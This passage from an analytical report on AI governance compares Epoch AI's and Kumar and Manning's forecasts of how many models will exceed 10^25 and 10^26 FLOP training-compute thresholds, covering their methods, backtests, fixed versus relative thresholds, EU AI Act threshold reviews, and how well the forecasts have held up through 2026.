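Whether those errors are small depends on the size of the counts. The mid-2025 list of models above 10^25 FLOP includes 18 announced in 2024. An error of 5 would be more than a quarter of a count that size, and an error of 8.5 would be nearly half. The same errors would matter less at lower thresholds, where there are more models. Epoch AI takes the results to mean that its forecast is "in the right ballpark". They can't support much more than that, since both tests use predictions for the same year.

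The tests also leave out part of the method. They extrapolate the trend in training compute rather than calculating the largest training run from investment, price-performance and duration, so they don't show whether Epoch AI can predict investment.

Epoch AI had earlier tested the compute trend by "predicting" the training compute of two later models from that of GPT-3, which OpenAI trained with about 3 × 10^23 FLOP in 2020. Growth of fourfold a year gives 10^25 FLOP by the release of GPT-4 in March 2023, and fivefold growth gives 3 × 10^25. Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-4 is in between, at about 2 × 10^25. The result for Gemini 1.0 Ultra was similarly good. But the growth rates came partly from models released after GPT-3. With only the data available in 2020, Epoch AI would have had to choose between growth of roughly threefold and sevenfold a year, and the resulting projections differ by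 a factor of almost 70 after five years.

The 2024 count that the backtests tried to predict was also probably missing many models. Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2025* (2025), which uses Epoch AI's data, listed 61 notable models for 2024. A year later, the figure for 2024 was 98. Epoch AI ran its backtests between these two counts. The late additions are more likely to be small models than large ones, so the counts at the highest thresholds may have changed little, but nobody appears to have repeated the backtests with the fuller data.

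### Is the number of notable models still growing?

The total number of models is one of the most important inputs, and the evidence for it is mixed. The median scenario uses growth of 18% a year, although the number has fallen slightly since 2021. Late entries explain at least part of that fall. The aggressive scenario extrapolates the 25% growth from before the fall, and the conservative scenario adds only three or four models a year.

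A straight line fits the data for 2010 to 2024 better than exponential growth does, but the exponential fits better if the data start in 2000, so the statistics don't settle which is right. Epoch AI preferred the exponential partly because the number of AI publications has also grown exponentially.

The two Stanford reports give a better idea of how much late entries matter.

| Year of release | Count in the 2025 report | Count in the 2026 report | Change |
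|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 75 | 78 | +4% |
| 2022 | 86 | 91 | +6% |
| 2023 | 105 | 119 | +13% |
| 2024 | 61 | 98 | +61% |
| 2025 | – | 95 | – |

The 2025 report's count for the most recent full year was badly incomplete, so Epoch AI was right that a fall in the latest data can be an illusion. In the 2026 report, which uses data from February 2026, the count rises until 2023 and then falls for two years. If the 2025 count eventually grows by 61%, as the 2024 count did, it will reach about 153. That would be growth of 13% a year since 2023, close to the long-run rate of 12% for notable base models. But Epoch AI may have become faster at adding models, in which case the 2025 count would grow by less and most of the fall would be real.

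This total could grow without an increase in the number of models the forecast counts, because Stanford's figures include models with no compute estimate. Such models may become more common if developers keep withholding details. Revisions also lower counts as well as raise them. The count for 2018 fell from 51 to 37 between the two reports, so Epoch AI must have removed or reclassified some older entries, and the trend since 2010 that the forecast extrapolates has shifted slightly too.

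### Better algorithms

The forecast has no input for algorithmic progress. Published estimates of how fast algorithms reduce the compute needed for a given performance range from 1.8-fold to 5.3-fold a year, and Epoch AI argues that it is unclear whether this progress raises or lowers spending. If AI stops improving at some level of compute, better algorithms get developers to that point sooner and investment slows. If there is no such limit, each new dollar buys a more capable model and investment may speed up. In the past, algorithmic efficiency and investment have grown together.

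A third possibility then occurred, in which investment kept growing but the leading models didn't get much larger. OpenAI trained GPT-5 with less compute than GPT-4.5 because, according to Epoch AI, it lacked the time and data to apply its new post-training methods to a model that large. Other developers made similar choices. The largest runs continued to grow about fivefold a year, but they didn't always produce the best models. Meta's Llama 4 Behemoth, for instance, didn't clearly outperform smaller competitors.

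This weakens the link between wanting a leading model and needing a record training run. Developers who can compete with a tenth or a hundredth of the largest run's compute have less reason to train near that scale, so the distribution would have fewer models near the top than it did historically.

Epoch AI expected the effect to be temporary. Developers had typically spent about 1% as much compute on post-training as on pre-training, and by one estimate, that proportion was growing tenfold every four months. At that rate, post-training compute would match pre-training compute in eight months, and further increases in post-training would raise total training compute almost in proportion. Epoch AI therefore thought training compute would return to its earlier trend, though "perhaps not for long".

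### Rules that change what they count

Epoch AI also leaves out any effect of regulation on the number of models above a threshold. *AI in 2030* lists tight regulation as one of the more credible reasons AI development might depart from its trends, along with a change in investor sentiment and shortages of chips or energy.

A threshold can lower the count without slowing AI progress if developers arrange their training to stay below it. Ansari cites work by Pistillo and Villalobos that identifies four ways to do this and still produce a highly capable model: fine-tuning a smaller pre-trained model, reusing parts of existing models, expanding a model the developer has already trained, or having the model do more computation when it answers. The last is especially convenient because none of the threshold rules Ansari reviewed places obligations on compute used after training.

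The incentive to stay under a threshold is strongest for a developer that expects to end up slightly over it, since a small cut in training compute would free it from the extra duties. A company planning a run at fifty times the threshold would have to give up far too much compute. Avoidance would therefore produce a cluster of models just under 10^25 or 10^26 FLOP and a gap just above. Epoch AI's method could not predict this pattern, because it draws models from a smooth distribution measured mostly before any of these rules existed.

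## How do Kumar and Manning forecast the number of models to 2028?

Kumar and Manning published their forecast in April 2025, a month before Epoch AI's. Their median projection for the end of 2028 is 165 released models above 10^25 FLOP and 81 above 10^26. Epoch AI starts from the largest training run, but Kumar and Manning start from the total compute used for AI and divide it up:

1. They project how much compute AI work will use each year.
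2. They assign part of it to training models that developers release.
3. They choose what share of that training compute goes to the year's largest run, which sets the size of the biggest model.
4. They divide the training compute between size bands, each covering a factor of ten.
5. They draw models at random within each band until they have used up its compute, then count the models above each threshold.

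They repeat this 1,000 times with different inputs. They then take the median of the results and a 90% prediction interval, which runs from the 5th to the 95th percentile.

The trends come from 296 notable models released between 2017 and 2023. Kumar and Manning started in 2017 because the transformer, the design behind most frontier models, appeared that year. They left out 2024 because many of its smaller models still seemed to be missing from Epoch AI's database.

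### How much compute goes into training

Kumar and Manning had two growth rates to choose from. The total training compute of notable models grew 6.3-fold a year between 2017 and 2023. Romeo Dean, in a forecast for the AI 2027 project, expected the compute used for all AI work to grow only 3.4-fold a year. His figure combines growth in the number of AI chips (1.35-fold), the efficiency of each chip (1.65-fold) and the share of chip capacity in use for AI (1.5-fold).

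Kumar and Manning gave Dean's figure three times as much weight because it came from a more detailed analysis:

0.75 × 3.4 + 0.25 × 6.3 ≈ 4.1

Kumar and Manning acknowledge that the weights are subjective. Growth of 3.4-fold a year multiplies compute by about 130 over four years, and growth of 6.3-fold a year multiplies it by almost 1,600.

Kumar and Manning assume that 40% of the compute goes to training released models in 2025 and 2026, and 30% in 2027 and 2028. The rest goes to running models for customers, experiments and other uses. Dean expected training's share to fall to 20% by the end of 2027, but Kumar and Manning thought this forecast assumed too much automation. There is little evidence for any of these figures. In GATE, an Epoch AI model of AI and the economy, training takes 90% of compute in 2024 and 70% in 2028.

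### Dividing the compute between large and small models

Kumar and Manning found a simple pattern in how each year's training compute was spread across models of different sizes:

share of compute used by models up to a given size = (size ÷ largest run)^k

If k is 1, models up to a tenth the size of the largest run together use a tenth of the compute. The other 90% goes to the top band, the models within a factor of ten of the largest. The next band down gets 9%, and the one below that 0.9%. In the historical data, k was between about 0.9 and 1.1, so Kumar and Manning draw it at random from that range. The top band then gets 87% to 92% of the compute.

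The largest run's share of the total has varied much more. GPT-3 used 46% of the training compute for notable models in 2020, while Google's Minerva used 15% in 2022. The forecast allows shares from 5% to 50%. A 50% share leaves room for at most two developers to train models that large, while a 5% share leaves room for twenty. Kumar and Manning expect more companies to train models near the frontier, so for 2025 to 2028 they give low shares more weight than high ones, with a median of about 16%.

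### A worked example for 2023

Notable models used 1.35 × 10^26 FLOP in total in 2023. The largest run, Gemini Ultra, used 5 × 10^25 FLOP, or 37% of the total. The table shows how Kumar and Manning divide this total into bands. The shares are recalculated from their FLOP figures because the percentages they print for the three smallest bands are a hundred times too low. The last column roughly estimates how many models each band has room for.

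| Size of model (FLOP) | Compute for the band (FLOP) | Share of total | Approximate number of models |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 × 10^24 to 5 × 10^25 | 1.22 × 10^26 | 90% | 6 |
| 5 × 10^23 to 5 × 10^24 | 1.16 × 10^25 | 8.6% | 6 |
| 5 × 10^22 to 5 × 10^23 | 1.36 × 10^24 | 1.0% | 7 |
| 5 × 10^21 to 5 × 10^22 | 1.43 × 10^23 | 0.1% | 7 |
| 5 × 10^20 to 5 × 10^21 | 1.51 × 10^22 | 0.01% | 8 |

The number of models in a band is the band's total compute divided by the average model size. If sizes are spread evenly on a logarithmic scale, the average is about 39% of the band's upper limit, or 2.0 × 10^25 FLOP in the first row. Dividing that band's 1.22 × 10^26 FLOP by this average gives about six models. On the same scale, roughly 70% of the top band is above the EU's upper threshold of 10^25 FLOP. About four of the six models should therefore exceed the threshold, which matches the four in the database.

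When k is 1, every band has room for the same number of models, and a simple formula gives that number. The top band gets 0.9 of the total compute, and the average model in it is 0.9 ÷ ln(10) of the largest run. The 0.9s cancel, and ln(10) is about 2.3, so

models per band = 2.3 ÷ largest run's share

For 2023, this is 2.3 ÷ 0.37, or about six again. Kumar and Manning illustrate the same relationship with an invented year in which developers use 10^30 FLOP for training. If the largest run takes 5% of the compute, each band has room for 56 models, but if it takes 50%, there is room for only about five. (Their numbers are about a quarter higher than the formula's because they use the midpoint of each band on a logarithmic scale, which is smaller than the average.)

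### The forecast

The figures are medians, with 90% prediction intervals in brackets. They count all models released by the end of each year.

| End of year | Models above 10^25 FLOP | Models above 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 23 (18–27) | 0 (0–0) |
| 2025 | 45 (32–64) | 7 (3–11) |
| 2026 | 77 (51–119) | 24 (12–38) |
| 2027 | 117 (76–201) | 47 (27–81) |
| 2028 | 165 (103–306) | 81 (45–148) |

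Kumar and Manning also project 27 models above 10^27 FLOP by the end of 2028, and three above 10^28.

The count above 10^25 FLOP grows faster than linearly, because developers release more such models each year, from 22 in 2025 to 32, 40 and 48 in the next three years. But it grows more slowly than exponentially, because the percentage increase in the total shrinks each year, from nearly 100% in 2025 to 71%, 52% and 41%.

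The formula for models per band explains this pattern. With the median share of 16%, each factor of ten in size has room for about 15 models a year. The number of new models above a threshold therefore depends on how many factors of ten separate it from the largest run:

new models in a year = (2.3 ÷ share) × log10(largest run ÷ threshold)

Applying Kumar and Manning's growth rates to the 2023 total gives almost the same results as their simulation.

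| Year | Total training compute (FLOP) | Largest run at the median share (FLOP) | New models above 10^25, by the formula | New models above 10^25, in the forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 2.3 × 10^27 | 3.6 × 10^26 | 23 | 22 |
| 2026 | 9.3 × 10^27 | 1.5 × 10^27 | 32 | 32 |
| 2027 | 2.9 × 10^28 | 4.5 × 10^27 | 39 | 40 |
| 2028 | 1.2 × 10^29 | 1.9 × 10^28 | 48 | 48 |

When compute grows 4.1-fold in a year, the largest training run grows by about 0.6 orders of magnitude, and the number of new models above the threshold is about nine higher than the year before. The increase is smaller in 2027, when training's share of compute falls. Because yearly additions rise by a roughly steady amount, the total number of models grows roughly with the square of time, which is faster than linear growth but slower than exponential growth.

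The published intervals mostly reflect uncertainty about how concentrated frontier training will be, and only slightly about how fast compute will grow. In 90% of draws, the largest run's share is between about 7% and 37%. Using the high share in the formula for all four years gives 92 models above 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2028, and using the low share gives 301, close to the published interval of 103 to 306. For 10^26 FLOP, the two shares give 44 and 142 models, compared with a published interval of 45 to 148.

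### What happens under other assumptions

Kumar and Manning reran the forecast with different inputs. The table shows the results for the end of 2028.

| Assumption | Models above 10^25 FLOP | Models above 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| Published forecast | 165 (103–306) | 81 (45–148) |
| Total compute grows about 3.7-fold a year | 150 (88–268) | 64 (34–123) |
| Total compute grows about 4.9-fold a year | 195 (115–363) | 101 (58–189) |
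| Every share from 5% to 50% equally likely for the largest run | 137 (88–287) | 68 (39–142) |
| 70% to 90% of compute goes to training | 221 (132–380) | 105 (59–183) |
| k between 0.5 and 0.7 | 359 (205–637) | 113 (63–196) |

Changing the growth rate has only a modest effect on the count, because the count depends on the logarithm of the largest run. Changing k has a much larger effect. At a k of 0.6, models a tenth of the size together get a quarter as much compute instead of a tenth, so there are about 2.5 times as many of them. By 2028, a model with just over 10^25 FLOP would be more than a thousand times smaller than the median largest run, and these extra small models would more than double the count.

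The last row gives Kumar and Manning's correction for models that never become notable. They don't say this correction is more accurate than the main forecast, but the published interval doesn't include this source of uncertainty.

Kumar and Manning also tested a k between 0.7 and 0.9, but they print the same results for this test as for the higher training share, so one set must be a mistake. The results almost certainly belong to the higher training share, because they include 46 models above 10^25 FLOP at the end of 2024, twice the main forecast, and GATE's training share for that year is a little over twice as high.

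### The check against 2020 to 2023

Kumar and Manning tested the method by using it to "predict" the number of notable models above each threshold from 2020 to 2023. The table gives the actual numbers, with the 90% intervals in brackets.

| Threshold | 2020 | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^23 FLOP | 2 (0–4) | 9 (8–27) | 29 (19–60) | 54 (36–128) |
| 10^24 FLOP | 0 (0–0) | 3 (0–3) | 8 (3–10) | 19 (13–44) |
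| 10^25 FLOP | 0 (0–0) | 0 (0–0) | 0 (0–0) | 4 (0–5) |

All 12 numbers are inside their intervals. Kumar and Manning consider this strong evidence that the forecast's intervals will also hold, but it is weaker than they think because they had already used data from 2017 to 2023 to choose the ranges for k and the largest run's share. They were therefore testing the method on years it had been fitted to. Epoch AI's backtests at least held back the later data.

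Four of the 12 cells also contain only zeros, because no notable model had come close to those thresholds. The other eight are cumulative totals, so a good match one year makes a good match the next year more likely. Even if they were independent, 90% intervals would contain all eight 43% of the time.

The version Kumar and Manning tested also differs from the one they used for the forecast. For 2020 to 2023, they treated every share from 5% to 50% as equally likely for the largest run. They then made low shares more likely for 2025 to 2028, which raised the median count of models above 10^25 FLOP from 137 to 165. The change may be reasonable, but the check did not test it.

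The result for 2024 is better evidence, because that year was outside the fitted data. The median estimate was 23 models above 10^25 FLOP, and Epoch AI had found 24. But Kumar and Manning set the year's largest training run to the actual figure for GPT-4o, so they did not have to predict the input that matters most.

### Relative thresholds

A relative threshold moves with the largest training run. In Kumar and Manning's example, a regulator could look up the largest run at the start of each three-month period. Its rules would then apply to any model trained in that period with at least a tenth as much compute.

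Kumar and Manning project how many new models would be covered each year at three distances from the largest run. The last column is the number of models per band at the median share, multiplied by the width of the range in factors of ten.

| Distance from the largest run | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 | 2028 | By the formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Within a factor of 3.2 | 6 (3–14) | 7 (2–16) | 8 (3–15) | 8 (3–17) | 7 |
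| Within a factor of 10 | 14 (7–25) | 15 (6–29) | 16 (7–31) | 15 (7–35) | 15 |
| Within a factor of 32 | 20 (12–39) | 22 (11–46) | 24 (11–50) | 23 (11–55) | 22 |

The medians barely change from year to year. Kumar and Manning suggest that regulators might value this stability, since they could plan for a steady workload.

However, the stability follows almost entirely from the assumptions. The formula has no term for the year or total compute. If the largest run takes 16% of the total and k is 1, there will be about 15 models within a factor of ten, however large the total becomes. Shares of 37% and 7% give 6 and 34 models, so the formula also reproduces most of the uncertainty. Kumar and Manning draw the share from the same range every year, so the median stays about the same.

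The assumption also fits poorly with their expectation that more and more developers will train near the frontier. If the largest run's median share fell from 16% to 8% by 2028, the number of models within a factor of ten of that run would double to about 29. In Epoch AI's median scenario, this group grows by 11% a year.

Past counts partly support the idea of stability. The number of notable models within a factor of ten of the largest run was 7 in 2020, 19 in 2021, 16 in 2022 and 11 in 2023. It shows no clear upward trend, even though training compute grew enormously. But it varied almost threefold, so a regulator that planned for 15 models a year would sometimes have had far too many staff or too few.

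The formula roughly fits those years too, giving 5 models for 2020, 15 for 2022 and 6 for 2023. The actual numbers are somewhat higher, probably in part because Kumar and Manning measure from the largest run to date. Gemini Ultra came out in December 2023, so most of that year's models only had to be close to a smaller record.

### Should the threshold be fixed or relative?

Comparing 165 models with 15 exaggerates the difference between the two kinds of threshold, because 165 is a running total and 15 counts only one year's new models. If models remained subject to the rules after release, a relative threshold at a tenth of the largest run would cover about 60 models from 2025 to 2028, and a fixed threshold of 10^26 FLOP would cover 81. The gap is proportionally much wider in 2028, when the relative threshold would add 15 models, the 10^26 threshold 34 and the 10^25 threshold 48.

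A relative threshold also suits the AI Act's definition of high-impact capabilities, which compares a model with the most advanced ones. It would spare smaller developers as the leading models use more training compute. David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, argued similarly that a proposed American threshold of 10^25 FLOP was about 100 times below the leading models and would burden small companies, according to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026).

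The main argument for a fixed threshold is that a model doesn't become safer because someone else trains a larger one. With Kumar and Manning's median inputs, the largest training run of 2028 would use 1.9 × 10^28 FLOP, and a relative threshold at a tenth of that would exempt a model trained with 10^27 FLOP. That model would have used more than twice the training compute of Grok-3, which had used the most of any model when they published. It would probably also be much more capable, because better algorithms get more out of the same compute. Kumar and Manning accept that the choice depends on whether risk comes from a model's absolute compute or from its position relative to the frontier.

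What a model can do and how it ranks among other models probably both matter. If a model can help someone make a biological weapon, its rank is mostly irrelevant. But people understand the abilities of the newest models least, and defences improve with time. *Training Compute Thresholds*, the Joint Research Centre study by Erben, Negele and colleagues, says that a capability may become less dangerous as society adapts to it, partly because other AI models can help with defence.

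Relative thresholds also have practical problems. Erben and colleagues warn that developers would find it harder to plan, and that leading companies could time or shape their disclosures to move the threshold. Secrecy makes this worse, because a regulator can't set a threshold at a tenth of the largest run without knowing how large that run was. If the regulator publishes the exact threshold, anyone can multiply it by ten to work out the leader's compute.

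A single unusual run could also exempt many other models. Erben and colleagues suggest following the overall trend in frontier training compute instead, which they describe as four- to fivefold growth a year, but that trend might not continue. A threshold that started at 10^26 FLOP in mid-2025 and rose at that rate would have reached about 10^27 by December 2026. That is twice the compute of Grok 4, the largest run known to Epoch AI that autumn, so the threshold would have covered no known model. A threshold at a tenth of the largest known run would have stayed at about 5 × 10^25.

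A regulator could also combine the two approaches, with basic duties above a fixed threshold and the most demanding evaluations only for models near the frontier. This would fit Kumar and Manning's suggestion to make the rules lighter for less risky models while expanding the regulator's capacity.

### EU work on updating the threshold

The Commission can change the 10^25 threshold through a delegated act, without reopening the whole law. Under Article 51, as reproduced by ai-act-law.eu, it must consider developments "such as algorithmic improvements or increased hardware efficiency". Better algorithms are a reason to lower the threshold, because they make a model with a given amount of compute more capable, but more efficient hardware is a reason to raise it, because it makes that compute cheaper and brings more models over the threshold.

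Erben and colleagues recommended a threshold of 10^26 FLOP, giving most weight to how many models regulators can realistically assess. They thought lowering the threshold should be a last resort, and preferred other tools, such as individual designation by the Commission, for models that become dangerous with less compute.

That recommendation looks riskier now. Erben and colleagues wrote that compute-based rules would fail if developers kept improving the same base models through post-training that takes little compute, but they saw no sign of this. According to Anthropic's December 2026 account, a threshold of 10^26 would miss most of that year's Claude models, including some at the frontier, unless the Commission designated them individually.

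Erben and colleagues do not expect any threshold to last. They recommend reviewing it twice a year, based on how many models it covers, how much recent models have improved and how quickly algorithms are becoming more efficient. Each new threshold would also have to allow for growth in the largest training runs, which double in size every six months at the rates they assume. They also suggest publishing a likely range for future thresholds, because a training run takes two to six months and developers could otherwise face an unexpected rule change partway through. In their detailed discussion, they favour continuous assessment by a permanent expert body, which could run alongside the reviews.

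France and Germany have also pressed for a higher threshold to reduce the burden on their own companies, according to Bertuzzi (2025), a reporter for the regulatory news service MLex. Experts including the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio supported a revision. The Commission planned to brief member states that September and preferred to keep the matter separate from its wider simplification of EU digital rules.

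LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) describes an internal Commission note from February that lists a review of the compute threshold among the year's priorities. Two months later, Bertuzzi's *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (2026) reported that the Commission still had not committed to an update, although tens of models were expected to pass 10^25 FLOP in the coming months. The threshold was unchanged when the Commission gained its enforcement powers that August.

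## Do the forecasts agree, and have they held up so far?

The two forecasts nearly agree up to the end of 2026 and then diverge. Nobody appears to have published a full count since mid-2025, so neither has had a proper test. The evidence since then suggests both are too high for models above 10^26 FLOP, partly because the largest training runs have grown much more slowly than Epoch AI assumed. Kumar and Manning's forecast still looks about right for models above 10^25 FLOP.

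### The same dates side by side

Epoch AI gives totals for the start of each year, while Kumar and Manning give them for the end, so Epoch AI's total for the start of 2027 is comparable to Kumar and Manning's for the end of 2026. The table shows median totals for models above 10^26 FLOP, with Kumar and Manning's 90% prediction intervals in brackets.

| End of year | Epoch AI | Kumar and Manning | Ratio |
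|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | about 10 | 7 (3–11) | 1.4 |
| 2026 | about 30 | 24 (12–38) | 1.3 |
| 2027 | about 80 | 47 (27–81) | 1.7 |

All three of Epoch AI's medians fall within Kumar and Manning's intervals, though the median of 80 is only just inside. If the number of models grew steadily between Epoch AI's totals for 2028 and 2030, it would be about 137 at the end of 2028, compared with Kumar and Manning's forecast of 81 (45–148).

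The pattern is similar at 10^25 FLOP. For mid-2026, the rough path worked out earlier from Epoch AI's projection gives 62 models, and the midpoint of Kumar and Manning's totals for the ends of 2025 and 2026 is 61. For mid-2028, the corresponding figures are 183 and 141.

### Why the gap widens after 2026

In 2027 alone, Epoch AI's median adds 50 models above 10^26 FLOP and Kumar and Manning's adds 23. A small part of the difference comes from the largest training run. With Epoch AI's median inputs, it would reach about 1.2 × 10^28 FLOP by mid-2027, which is 2.7 times Kumar and Manning's median for that year. Putting the larger run into the formula for Kumar and Manning's method gives

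(2.3 ÷ 0.16) × log10(1.2 × 10^28 ÷ 10^26) ≈ 30 new models

That explains seven of the extra 27. The other 20 come from differences in how the two methods distribute models below the largest run. Epoch AI expects about eight models in 2027 within a factor of ten of the largest run, so most of its 50 must be below that range. Kumar and Manning expect 16 within a factor of ten, which leaves about seven more above 10^26.

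Kumar and Manning's method puts roughly the same number of models in every factor of ten of training compute, while Epoch AI's puts few near the largest run and many more one or two orders of magnitude below it. Those smaller models don't count while the largest run is only about ten times the threshold, but they do once it is a hundred times the threshold, and Epoch AI's total then grows faster than Kumar and Manning's.

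### Why agreement is weak evidence

Both forecasts extrapolate from Epoch AI's database of notable models, and Epoch AI's longer period includes every year of data that Kumar and Manning used. If the database misses models, or if its compute estimates are too high, both forecasts will be wrong in the same direction.

The people involved in the two forecasts also overlap. Kumar and Manning thank David Owen, Ben Cottier and Josh You for feedback, and all three have worked on Epoch AI's research. Romeo Dean, whose projection of AI compute has three-quarters of the weight in Kumar and Manning's growth rate, commented on a draft of Epoch AI's forecast. This overlap isn't improper, but the forecasts also date from the same spring and use the same data, so they are only partly independent. A forecast built from chip sales or company budgets would be a better check.

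### The counts so far

Kumar and Manning's median forecast for the number of models above 10^25 FLOP is 45 (32–64) at the end of 2025 and 77 (51–119) at the end of 2026. The latest published list has 33 models. Epoch AI compiled it in mid-2025 and had not extended it by late November 2026. Ten of the 33 models are speculative, and eight of those have no compute figure.

The 33 models on the list already fall within the interval for the end of 2025, so that forecast could fail only if the total rose above the interval. To reach 51, the low end of the interval for 2026, developers would have to announce one model a month for the 18 months after the list. They announced 1.5 a month in 2024. To exceed the high end, 119, they would have to announce almost five a month, so the interval will probably hold. If the pace of 2024 and early 2025 has continued, the total is now 60 to 75, slightly under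 Kumar and Manning's median, but that is an extrapolation.

There is much less evidence at 10^26 FLOP. Only two models on Epoch AI's list have figures that high, Grok-3 and Claude Opus 4, and the figure for Claude Opus 4 is speculative. Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025, brings the count to three. GPT-4.5 would bring it to four if its entry used the later hardware evidence instead of test scores. Nesov's revised guess for the Claude Opus 4 series, about 7 × 10^25, would put Opus 4 below 10^26 and reduce the count by one.

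Between two and four identifiable models were above 10^26 FLOP at the end of 2025, compared with forecasts of 7 and about 10. The true number is probably higher, because some models without a compute figure, such as Gemini 2.5 Pro, could be over the threshold, as could others from the second half of the year. But reaching Epoch AI's total would take at least six more, which seems like a lot.

Kumar and Manning's median forecast for 2026 requires 17 new models above 10^26 FLOP, and Epoch AI's requires 20. Anthropic has said that it trained most of its 2026 Claude models with less compute than that, so other developers would have to release nearly all of the new models. Both medians look too high, but I would not yet call the lower end of Kumar and Manning's interval unlikely, since it requires only 12 models in total.

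### The largest training runs

The next table compares the largest known runs with what each forecast implies. The Epoch AI figures are based on the middle values of its inputs, and the Kumar and Manning figures are based on their median share for the largest run of the year.

| Model | Released | Estimated compute (FLOP) | Epoch AI's inputs | Kumar and Manning's inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok-3 | February 2025 | 4.6 × 10^26 | 6.7 × 10^26 | 3.6 × 10^26 |
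| Grok 4 | July 2025 | 5 × 10^26 | 1.1 × 10^27 | 3.6 × 10^26 |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | almost 10^27 | 4.4 × 10^27 | 1.5 × 10^27 |

The largest known training run grew only about 1.6-fold a year from Grok-3 to GPT-6 Astra. Epoch AI's dashboard still gives 5-fold growth a year for frontier language models, but that is an average since 2020, which is compatible with a year and a half of slower growth. By September 2026 the largest known run was less than a quarter of the size Epoch AI's forecast implies. It was two-thirds of Kumar and Manning's median and well inside their range. A larger secret run would bring the total closer to Epoch AI's forecast, but a run of around 10^27 FLOP, Greenblatt's guess for Claude Mythos, would not change these comparisons much.

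Part of the explanation is that OpenAI trained GPT-5 with less compute than GPT-4.5. Continuing the pattern of earlier GPT models would have taken about 10^27 FLOP, according to Transformer. OpenAI reached roughly that amount a year later with GPT-6 Astra.

Info Data's *Quanta matematica serve per addestrare un’intelligenza artificiale?* (2026) takes the Astra figure from a New York Times graphic by Aatish Bhatia, who used Epoch AI's estimates. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, dates the graphic to 15 October and gives 1.8 × 10^19 operations for GPT-1. Info Data puts Astra's training compute at over 50 million times GPT-1's, so the original estimate is probably between 9 × 10^26 and 10^27. A September summary of Epoch AI's findings lists Grok 4 as the largest known run, presumably because it predates the Astra estimate.

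The known hardware details are consistent with a training run of 10^27 FLOP. OpenAI called Astra its largest training run yet and said it used more than 100,000 chips in Texas, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). PC Gamer's *Jensen Huang says 100,000 Nvidia GPUs were used to train OpenAI's latest* identifies the chips as Nvidia's Grace Blackwell generation. Each chip has a peak speed of about 2.5 × 10^15 FLOP/s with 16-bit numbers, so at 40% utilisation 100,000 of them would take 116 days to do 10^27 FLOP, which is an ordinary length for a large run. With 8-bit numbers, the run could have taken half as long.

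OpenAI's next run may be much larger. PC Gamer also reports plans to bring 400,000 chips online. Four times as many chips running for the same time would do about 4 × 10^27 FLOP. That is close to Kumar and Manning's median for 2027 and about a third of what Epoch AI's inputs give for mid-2027.

### Installed compute and the share spent on training

Kumar and Manning assumed that the compute used for AI would grow 4.1-fold a year. According to Epoch AI, the world's AI computing capacity grew 2.6-fold in the year to 2026. Epoch AI also estimates that the total compute of AI chips sold each quarter has grown 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from about 6-fold in 2023.

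The two rates don't measure quite the same thing. Dean projects that the stock of AI compute will grow 2.25-fold a year, slightly slower than before, and that the share of it in use for AI will grow another 1.5-fold a year. Replacing 2.25 with the measured 2.6 gives total growth of 3.9-fold a year, close to Kumar and Manning's 4.1. But 4.1-fold growth is probably too fast, because the share can't grow 1.5-fold a year for long. It would multiply by five in four years, so it would have to start below 20%, which is hard to believe of chips that companies buy for AI.

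However, known training runs support the forecast's total for 2025. The 2025 models with published compute figures, including Grok 4, add up to about 1.3 × 10^27 FLOP. That is more than half of the 2.3 × 10^27 FLOP implied by Kumar and Manning's median, and it excludes models without published figures.

Kumar and Manning's 40% share for training is harder to test, because no company appears to have published a comparable figure. It is surely too high as a share of all AI compute. About 740,000 H100s running at 40% utilisation could perform their implied training total for 2026, 9.3 × 10^27 FLOP, in a year. Epoch AI estimates that Broadcom shipped the equivalent of 2 million H100s in the third quarter of 2026 alone, counting only the chips it makes with Google.

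This has a limited effect on the count, because the forecast starts from the training totals in the database and grows them, so the count depends mainly on changes in the share. It does show that a lack of hardware didn't keep the largest runs small. The largest data centre of November 2026 could repeat the GPT-6 Astra run in about 15 days at the speed Epoch AI's forecast assumes.

### What the smaller runs do to each forecast

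If the largest training run of 2026 stays at 10^27 FLOP, the models above 10^26 FLOP are those within a factor of ten of the largest, which makes both forecasts for the year easy to rework.

| Assumptions for 2026 | New models above 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|
| Epoch AI, as published | 20 |
| Epoch AI, with a largest run of 10^27 | about 7 |
| Kumar and Manning, as published | 17 |
| Kumar and Manning, with a largest run of 10^27 and total compute as forecast | about 21 |
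| Kumar and Manning, with a largest run of 10^27 and total compute growing 2.6-fold a year from 2024 | about 9 |

Reducing the size of the largest training run always lowers Epoch AI's count. It can raise the count in Kumar and Manning's method because, if total compute is unchanged, the compute that run no longer uses goes to other models. In the fourth row, the industry trains many models of similar size, while in the fifth it uses its chips for something else. Anthropic's statement and the growth in customer use both favour the fifth.

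If seven were the right number, Epoch AI's published figure for the year would be off by 13, compared with an average error of 5 in its two-year backtest.

### Why scoring is hard

The actual count of models is itself an estimate, and it can change by more than the forecast's error. Kumar and Manning's median for the end of 2024 was 23 models above 10^25 FLOP, which is one below the 24 they checked it against but one above the 22 that the mid-2025 list gives for that date.

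The cause may be mismatched dates rather than a revision. Kumar and Manning cite an Epoch AI post from 15 April 2025, which says that six new models in two months had brought the total to 30. That implies a total of 24 in mid-February 2025, so Kumar and Manning may have compared a forecast for December with a count from February.

The count of models above 10^26 FLOP is similarly unclear. Kumar and Manning wrote in April 2025 that two public models were above this threshold. One was Grok-3. GPT-4.5 is the obvious candidate for the other, which can't have been Claude Opus 4 because Anthropic didn't announce that model until May. But by mid-2025 Epoch AI put GPT-4.5 at 6.4 × 10^25 FLOP, below the threshold. If GPT-4.5 was the second model, it left the count without anyone learning much about how OpenAI trained it.

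Epoch AI is slow to add less prominent models, so a forecast scored too early will look too high. Epoch AI has also changed its definition of "frontier" models, from the top five by training compute in April 2025 to the top ten, and then back to the top five.

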